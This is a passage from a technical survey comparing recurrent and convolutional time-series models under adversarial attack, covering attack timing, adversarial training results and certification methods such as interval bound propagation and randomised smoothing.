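| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ATSG | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Summed gradients | – | 15.5% |

The strongest consistent attack did about a seventh of the damage of the strongest inconsistent one. The older attacks lost far more of their effect, mainly because choosing at random among conflicting values is a poor way to satisfy the constraint. FGSM kept only 4.4% of its effect. By the first-order rule given earlier for transfer attacks, the chosen signs would have matched the signs of a window's own gradient on about 52% of its total gradient magnitude, hardly better than chance. This figure is rough because the squared error is not linear, but it suggests that an attack often needs to change the same reading in opposite directions for neighbouring windows.

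Even 15.5% may be too high for an attack on live data. The summed gradients come from the whole test series, including windows that end after the reading in question, and the loss uses the true future values. An attacker who alters an archive has this information, but one who alters a live sensor would have to plan from forecasts, as Joe and colleagues did.

The constraint might also affect the two architectures differently. In a recurrence with a = 0.9, about 65% of the weight lies on the latest ten readings. Each reading therefore matters mostly to the ten or so windows in which it is recent, so the attacker has few conflicts between windows to resolve when choosing how to change it. A convolutional network with global average pooling gives a reading similar weight in nearly all the windows that contain it. Requiring consistency could then protect the convolutional network more, and comparisons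 that perturb each window separately would overstate its vulnerability. No published work seems to have tested this.

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, consider both kinds of attacker, one who perturbs each item in the stream once and one who perturbs it anew in every window. The model adds random Gaussian noise to its inputs, with standard deviation σ. If the attacker's changes have an average L2 size of ε per item, the model's average accuracy over the stream falls by at most

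w · erf(ε / (2√2σ)),

where w is the number of items in a window and erf is the Gauss error function. The bound does not depend on the length of the stream, and it is the same for both attackers, because either way each output depends on at most w altered items. At ε = σ/2 it allows a loss of 39 percentage points for w = 2 and 99 points for w = 5, which is no guarantee at all. An item can be large, however. In the activity-recognition experiment, each one held 250 time steps from six motion channels, or five seconds of data.

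This budget is an average over the stream, so the attacker can save it for the moments that matter most. For example, an attacker might leave a trading model alone until it is about to recommend buying or selling.

Kumar and colleagues add that known guarantees for models that use their whole history weaken as the stream grows and eventually become useless. These guarantees have to hold for any function of the history, so their weakening is not necessarily an argument against carrying state. Miller and Hardt showed that a stable recurrent network behaves much like a sliding-window model with a long enough window. The proofs behind these guarantees also give only upper limits on the damage, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that theirs is tight.

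### Errors that last through a scan

A convolutional network with no memory can still make the same mistake many times in a row. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (April 2026) shows this on CERN's beam-loss signals. Operators rotate a bent crystal until it guides stray particles into an absorber, an effect called channeling. During channeling, losses near the crystal usually fall while losses at the absorber peak sharply. The network classifies each window as channeling, no channeling or "partial well", a weaker effect at the wrong angle, and the operators watch how the class probabilities change over the whole rotation.

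The perturbation combines the shared and individual parts described earlier. In channel c at time t, it is

δₜ,c = σ_c(0.10uₜ + 0.02vₜ,c), with every u and v between −1 and 1,

where σ_c is the channel's standard deviation in the window. Each channel can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the shared part moves both the same way, so they can move apart by at most 0.04. An ordinary L∞ budget of 0.12 would let them move apart by 0.24. That is a large advantage for an attacker here, because the sign of channeling is that the two signals move in opposite directions. With the ordinary budget, the network's robust accuracy was 0.669, compared with 0.794 for the structured one.

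To define robustness over a scan, the researchers look for an "adversarial sequence", a run of consecutive windows in which the attack changes every prediction and all overlapping readings keep the same false values. In each later window, the attacker can choose only the newest reading's perturbation. The run ends when no allowed choice changes the next prediction, and a run of length one counts as spurious. A sequence is smooth if the class probabilities change by less than a small amount κ between consecutive windows.

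Proving that a run must end requires ruling out every allowed value of the new reading, which is harder than failing to find one that extends the run. The search is small because the reading has only two channels. But a run that ends under this step-by-step rule might have lasted longer if the attacker had chosen the earlier values with later windows in mind.

The experiment used this kind of planning to optimise one perturbation of a recorded scan against windows 190 to 205 together. The predictions in this region changed smoothly from channeling to partial well. In practice, the operators would miss the correct angle and have to repeat the scan. The researchers present this as a proof of concept on a single scan, so they give no success rate. Like the attack of Su and colleagues, the experiment used the complete recording.

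The persistence can easily be explained without memory. The network averages its features over 630 positions, and moving the window by one reading changes few of them, so a perturbation that fools the network by a wide margin on one window will usually fool it on the next. Waiting for several windows to give the same result would filter out isolated errors, but it would not have stopped this attack.

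### Agents that carry a memory

The most complete data on the timing of attacks against models with carried memory come from robot control. In the ARB4WM benchmark (June 2026), Zhang and colleagues attacked four agents from the Dreamer family. Each agent has a world model, a network that learns to predict how the agent's surroundings will change. The agent combines each new camera image with a recurrent state and chooses its actions from the result.

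The timing experiment used four simulated control tasks and budgets from 0 to 0.12. The next table shows results for two of the agents, averaged over five kinds of optimised attack. A score of 1 means the maximum possible return at every budget.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| First half of the episode | 0.712 | 0.637 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.782 | 0.765 |
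| Every other frame | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.953 | 0.928 |

Random noise on every frame left scores of 0.912 and 0.872, so the optimised attacks did much more harm than noise.

Attacking the first half reduced both agents' performance more than attacking the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent state, which stores early errors and passes them on to later decisions. Memory must carry some of the damage, since each altered image changes a state that later actions depend on. But an early attack would probably be worse even for an agent with no memory, because it can leave the robot in a bad position that it has to recover from, while a late attack cannot take away the reward already earned.

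The results for scattered frames suggest that the memory recovers quickly. If we assume R2-Dreamer would score about 0.97 without an attack, attacking every frame lowers its score by about 0.46, and attacking every other frame lowers it by half as much, 0.23. Attacking every fourth frame lowers it by only about 0.04, although a quarter of the full loss would be 0.11. Three clean images in a row seem to correct most of the error.

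These attacks may also understate how much an attacker can exploit memory, because they choose each frame's perturbation for its immediate effect, as Joe and colleagues' greedy attacker did. One of the five tries to push the recurrent state as far as possible from its clean value, but it was less harmful than the attack on the agent's estimate of future reward. When applied to every frame, the attack on the recurrent state left R2-Dreamer with a score of 0.540, compared with 0.442 for the attack on estimated reward.

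Separating the effects of memory from those of physical position would take a different experiment. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), which studies robot policies after an adversarial patch has disappeared from view, saves the simulator and controller states together and checks that restoring them reproduces the original run. With such checkpoints, a robot could be started from the position where an attack left it but with the memory from a clean run, or from the clean run's position with the memory from the attacked run. Comparing its performance in the two cases would show whether the attack's lasting harm came mostly from the robot's position or from its memory.

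The benchmark has no agent without recurrence, so it can't show that carried memory makes an agent weaker overall. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, offers a closer comparison. It describes an attack called TrojanWorld on R2-Dreamer and on TD-MPC2, an agent that uses a limited number of recent observations. The two agents behaved differently after the trigger was removed.

Memory can also help. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) found that an LSTM policy, which uses past observations as well as the present one, can be more robust when an attacker alters what the agent observes, probably because the agent can weigh a false observation against earlier ones. In the water-tank experiment, the LSTM's long memory made a false reading less disruptive at first, but the disruption took longer to fade.

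## Adversarial training and certified bounds

Nearly all the models compared so far were trained only on clean data. An engineer who expects attacks can instead train a model on perturbed windows, or try to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes its output. If a gap between recurrent and convolutional networks disappears after adversarial training, that gap is a poor basis for choosing between them in a defended system.

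### The cost of training against an attack

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss when an attacker perturbs every training window as harmfully as possible:

minimise over θ: average over (X, y) of max J(f_θ(X + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights. Each attack step and each weight update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training with a five-step attack takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

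Adversarial training slows both architectures by the same factor, but recurrent networks are slower to begin with. On a window of 80 readings, one forward and one backward pass through an LSTM layer take 160 steps that must run in order. With a five-step attack, that becomes 960 steps per weight update. A convolutional layer processes all 80 positions at once, so a four-layer network needs 48 layer calculations in sequence for the same update. Each LSTM step involves less arithmetic than a whole convolutional layer, so the real difference in running time is smaller than these counts suggest.

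Researchers may use fewer attack steps for the LSTM to save time, which would weaken its defence. Gradient masking can also weaken the defence. If the attack finds only harmless perturbations during training, the network does not learn to resist harmful ones.

### How much accuracy the models recover

Galib and Bashyal retrained each of their seven models on a mixture of clean and perturbed windows, separately for FGSM, BIM and PGD. The table shows accuracy on the EEG task under each attack, before and after this training.

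| Model | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| GRU | 0.81 | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| CNN | 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.68 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.68 |

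Galib and Bashyal conclude that the LSTM and GRU recover slightly better than the other models. On the EEG task, this is mostly because they had lost more. The LSTM lost 23 points under FGSM and regained 22 after adversarial training, while the convolutional network lost 11 and regained 12. Under PGD, the LSTM regained 3 of the 20 points it had lost, and the convolutional network regained 2 of 12. The convolutional network led the LSTM by 7 points under FGSM before adversarial training, but the LSTM led by 3 afterward. The convolutional network's lead under PGD hardly changed.

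The large recovery under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, because Galib and Bashyal appear to have tested the retrained models on perturbed windows computed for the original models. A white-box attacker would compute new perturbations against the retrained model. FGSM also uses a fixed step of ε, so a network trained on many FGSM-perturbed windows can learn to recognise and undo the pattern while remaining vulnerable to other changes of the same size.

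The results for BIM and PGD fit this explanation. Most models recovered almost completely from BIM but much less from PGD. Galib and Bashyal also suggest that this difference comes from PGD's random starts, which make its perturbations less predictable. Attacking the FGSM-trained models with fresh PGD perturbations would show how much real robustness they had gained.

On the forecasting tasks, the gap between the two families nearly disappeared after training. The errors of the LSTM and the convolutional network were within 0.02 of each other on all five datasets, under both FGSM and PGD. On hurricane intensity, the FGSM error fell from 0.30 to 0.29 for the LSTM and from 0.39 to 0.29 for the convolutional network. But this test has the same weakness, so the gap might reappear under a new attack.

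### Stronger training and cheaper defences

The results of training against newly computed perturbations are more convincing. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, the CERN researchers fine-tuned their trained convolutional network on PGD perturbations computed during training. Robust accuracy rose from 0.872 to 0.919 at half the normal budget, from 0.794 to 0.862 at the full budget, and from 0.392 to 0.578 at twice the budget. Clean accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.943, a difference of one window in the test set of 296. They also found that fine-tuning worked better than adversarial training from scratch.

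The gain of 18.6 points at the largest budget is similar to many of the gaps between architectures in the classification studies. A comparison could therefore favour either family if only one model had received this training. The CERN study had no recurrent network, so it does not show whether an LSTM would gain as much.

Earlier work on time series mostly compared defences instead of models. Galib and Bashyal describe a 2020 benchmark that tested adversarial training, feature denoising and TRADES on a single classifier. TRADES adds a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs differ.

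Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its data without running an attack, takes much less computation than adversarial training. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) introduced five such methods, the most demanding of which increased computation by 14.07%. An ensemble of all five gave better protection than PGD training. But ensembles can be hard to attack well, so such a result is convincing only if the attack uses gradients from the whole ensemble.

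No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied the same defence to a recurrent and a convolutional sensor model and then run new attacks on both defended models.

### Interval arithmetic

Even a strong attack can miss a harmful perturbation, so showing that a model is robust to every possible attack requires a proof. The simplest method replaces each reading x with the range [x − ε, x + ε], then computes a range for each operation in the network that contains every possible result. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation within ε can change the decision.

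In an LSTM, the forget gate multiplies the old cell value. Suppose the gate lies in [0.8, 0.9] and the cell value in [1.0, 1.2]. The product then lies in

[0.8 × 1.0, 0.9 × 1.2] = [0.8, 1.08],

so the range widens from 0.2 to 0.28, although the gate never exceeds 0.9. The new width has two parts:

0.85 × 0.2 + 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.17 + 0.11 = 0.28.

The old uncertainty shrinks to 0.17, but the uncertainty in the gate adds 0.11 because it multiplies a stored value of about 1.1. If new content adds 0.165 at every step, enough to hold the cell at 1.1 when the gate is 0.85, the range keeps widening towards [0.825, 1.65], about four times its original width.

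This much widening is real if an attacker can choose the gate's value freely at every step. But the gate and the cell usually depend on some of the same readings, and interval arithmetic ignores the connection. Suppose one perturbed reading u, between −1 and 1, determines both:

f = 0.85 + 0.05u, c = 1.1 − 0.1u.

The gate and the cell have the same ranges as before, but the gate is highest when the cell is lowest. Their product therefore ranges only from 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, a true width of 0.06. Interval arithmetic gives a range almost five times as wide.

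### Why the bounds loosen over time

The LSTM feeds this excess width back into itself, because the hidden state influences the next step's gates. Suppose that raising the cell value by 1 lowers the next forget gate by 0.2. With a gate near 0.85 and a cell near 1.1, a small change in the cell is multiplied by about

0.85 − 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.63

at each step, so it dies out quickly. Interval arithmetic cannot use the minus sign, because it treats the two effects as independent. It multiplies the width by 0.85 + 0.22 = 1.07 instead. Over 80 steps, the real change almost vanishes while the calculated range grows more than 200-fold.

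Even a linear recurrence can have this problem if its state has more than one entry. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with a state of two numbers and inputs between −ε and ε. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length, so the true state never moves further than about 4.7ε from zero. But interval arithmetic can only describe a box with sides parallel to the axes. A box that holds a square turned by 45 degrees must be √2 times as wide as the square, so the computed range grows by a factor of 0.85 × √2 ≈ 1.2 per step. After t steps, each entry's computed range reaches 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) in either direction, which is about 30ε after 14 steps and over five million ε after 80.

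Xie and Alanwar also construct a small LSTM in which the effects of a perturbation stay proportional to ε, but the calculated range of the hidden state grows to a width of at least 0.94 no matter how small ε is. Each entry of the hidden state must lie between −1 and 1, so a range this wide gives little information.

In a convolutional network, the number of stages depends on the depth, not the window length. A nine-layer network has nine stages whether the window holds 100 readings or 1,000, while an LSTM layer has one stage per reading. Interval arithmetic gives the exact output range for a single filter, with a half-width of ε times the filter's gain. Over several layers, the computed range can become as loose as the product of layer gains discussed earlier.

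Some recurrent models avoid this loss. In the one-number recurrence with a = 0.9, the highest and lowest possible states always come from the previous highest and lowest, respectively, so the range is exact at every step. Xie and Alanwar prove a similar result for Mamba and other models whose state entries evolve separately, each with a nonnegative multiplier that does not depend on the state. Once the ranges of the multipliers and inputs are known, carrying them through time adds no further looseness. LSTMs and GRUs are harder to bound tightly because they mix the entries of the state and their gates depend on the previous state.

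### Verifiers that keep track of the readings

Better methods describe each value as a function of the readings as well as a range. They enclose each nonlinear operation between two simple linear functions. For the gate example, two valid limits on the product are

f + 0.8c − 0.8 ≤ fc ≤ 1.2f + 0.8c − 0.96.

Substituting the formulas for f and c gives a lower limit of 0.93 − 0.03u and an upper limit of 0.94 − 0.02u. The minimum of the lower limit is 0.90 and the maximum of the upper limit is 0.96, which here is the exact range.

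*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) certifies the robustness of convolutional networks that include pooling, batch normalisation and shortcut connections. It uses the structure of the convolutional layers to run up to 17 times faster than one earlier certification algorithm and up to 11 times faster than another.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended linear bounds to simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The method bounds each product of a gate and another value with one plane above and one below. It works backwards from the output to the input, then searches for the largest ε at which the bounds still guarantee the correct class. The calculation is slow because the method finds each plane by gradient descent. On a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four time steps and a day for those with 14.

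Cert-RNN uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, like the formulas in u above. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP (2022)*, Cert-RNN gives tighter bounds than POPQORN and runs at least 19 times faster.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, a verifier that brought certification to speech and motion-sensor data. For each gate product, Prover samples points on the curved surface, fits a plane to them and shifts the plane until it bounds the whole surface. It then repeats the fit on four triangular parts of the surface and searches for the mixture of the five planes that best supports the proof.

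Ryou and colleagues tested the method on recordings of spoken digits, using a two-layer LSTM with 32 units per layer. The recordings averaged 14.7 time steps, or less than 0.4 seconds of sound. The perturbations peaked at 70 to 90 decibels below the signal's peak, or 0.003% to 0.03% of its amplitude. They certified more recordings by mixing the planes than by using a single plane. They also verified a four-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer that classified motion-sensor data.

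*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) tightens POPQORN's bounds for simple recurrent networks by splitting a proof into cases. If the input to a ReLU may lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.09, the usual linear upper bound allows an output of up to 0.028 for an input of 0, when the true output is 0. This error carries into later time steps. Treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases removes the error, but every further split can double the number of cases. Lin and Hong therefore split only the units that seem most important to the output, starting with the earliest time steps. This certified more inputs on two image-based tasks, but they did not test LSTMs.

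Preprocessing can make even a convolutional network hard to certify. The CERN classifier divides each window by its own standard deviation, so a verifier has to bound a variance, a square root and a division before the first filter. Standard tools need special rules for these operations, and the researchers used attacks instead of certification.

### When a small certified ε reflects a loose proof

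The smallest perturbation that changes a decision lies between the largest ε that a verifier can certify and the size of the smallest successful attack found. Ko and colleagues measured both for LSTMs with 32 units that read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 steps. The table shows averages in the L∞ norm.

| Time steps | Certified ε | Size of successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
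| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

As the number of steps increased from 4 to 14, the LSTM's certified ε fell by half, while the attack needed a 24% larger perturbation. The certificates alone suggest that the 14-step LSTM is much weaker. The attack results do not, but longer sequences may also have made the attack less effective. The true minimum perturbation could lie anywhere between these two bounds, and the gap between them widens as the number of steps grows.

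The effect also occurs in networks without gates. For simple recurrent networks of the same size, the certified ε fell from 0.0190 to 0.0083 over the same sequence lengths, and was slightly below the LSTM's at each length.

A convolutional network can have a larger certified ε than an LSTM without being more robust. Suppose a verifier certifies the convolutional network up to 0.05 and an attack fools it at 0.10, while the figures for the LSTM are 0.01 and 0.20. The smallest perturbation that fools the network is then between 0.05 and 0.10 for the convolutional network and between 0.01 and 0.20 for the LSTM, so either could be more robust. We could use the certificates to rank the two on a given window only if one network's certified ε were larger than the perturbation that fools the other.

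In a small example from Ryou and colleagues, an LSTM cell is correct if one output always exceeds another. Whether the proof succeeded depended on the planes used to bound each product in the cell. With a single plane for each product, the calculated lower bound on the difference between the outputs was −0.11, so the proof failed. Mixing planes raised that bound to 0.01, and the proof succeeded for the same cell and inputs.

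Xie and Alanwar found a much larger effect in trained networks. They tested two-layer LSTMs and GRUs that classify film reviews, perturbing one word at a time. Interval arithmetic could certify robustness to some perturbation of a word next to the end of the text. By 16 words back, the typical certified size had fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value or less, and from 128 words back it was zero. With zonotopes, the certified size was still at least a tenth of its initial value on most reviews up to 128 words back for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM. With CROWN, which uses linear bounds, it was still at least a tenth at 64 words back on every review tested, but each bound took nearly three minutes to compute.

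The networks were mostly stable on these texts, so a small change in the state typically shrank over time, but the interval calculation enlarged it by 17% to 130% per word. The same calculation applies to an LSTM reading sensor windows.

Training also affects how tight a proof is. A network can learn from the interval bound by minimising the largest loss that interval arithmetic allows. Xie and Alanwar compared the interval bound's loss of certainty with an estimate from the gradients. For Mamba and similar models, the bound's loss was between 508 and 178,000 times the estimate after ordinary training, but only about twice the estimate after training on the bounds. In their first experiments, training on the bounds reduced clean accuracy to between 62% and 68%, compared with 86% or more for ordinary models. Later changes to the method raised one type of model's accuracy to about 84%. Certified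 values are thus comparable between architectures only if both networks had the same kind of training.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing feeds the model many noisy copies of a window and bases the decision on all the outputs. The proof uses only the properties of the noise, so it does not need to follow ranges through gates or filters and applies equally to recurrent and convolutional networks.

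Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use this method for anomaly detectors. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 1,000 copies of each window and take the median anomaly score. A perturbation with an L2 norm of r can move this median no further than the percentiles

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

of the original scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile is above the alarm threshold, no perturbation of that size can silence the alarm. Because the percentiles are estimates from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

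For r = 0.25 and a window of 50 readings from one sensor, the corresponding L∞ budget is only 0.25/√50, or about 0.035. With 14 sensors, it is about 0.009.

Liu and colleagues convert the L2 guarantee into a dynamic time warping (DTW) guarantee, which also covers small shifts in timing. The conversion weakens the guarantee considerably for signals that change quickly. If every reading in a 50-reading window differs by as much as 0.1 from another reading within four steps, any L2 guarantee below about 0.71 gives no DTW guarantee. The table shows the average certified DTW distance for three detectors with windows of 50 readings, and the share of windows with any guarantee.

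| Data | COUTA | TimesNet | DeepSVDDTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.037 (51%) | 0.039 (51%) | 0.052 (54%) |
| Mars rover | 0.057 (56%) | 0.056 (62%) | 0.123 (74%) |
| Server machines | 0.083 (78%) | 0.032 (57%) | 0.255 (94%) |
| Water | 0.070 (95%) | 0.120 (99%) | 0.189 (99%) |

TimesNet is the convolutional model from the forecasting comparisons. The three detectors also differ in how they learn what is normal, so the results do not isolate the effect of architecture. Liu and colleagues attribute DeepSVDDTS's strong results to how well it handles noisy data.

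The certified distance also depends on the noise level σ. On the Mars rover data, raising σ from 0.1 to 2.0 increased COUTA's average certified distance from 0.003 to 0.294 but lowered its F1 score from 0.841 to 0.739. A comparison of an LSTM with a convolutional network should therefore use the same σ for both and report each model's accuracy with the noise added.
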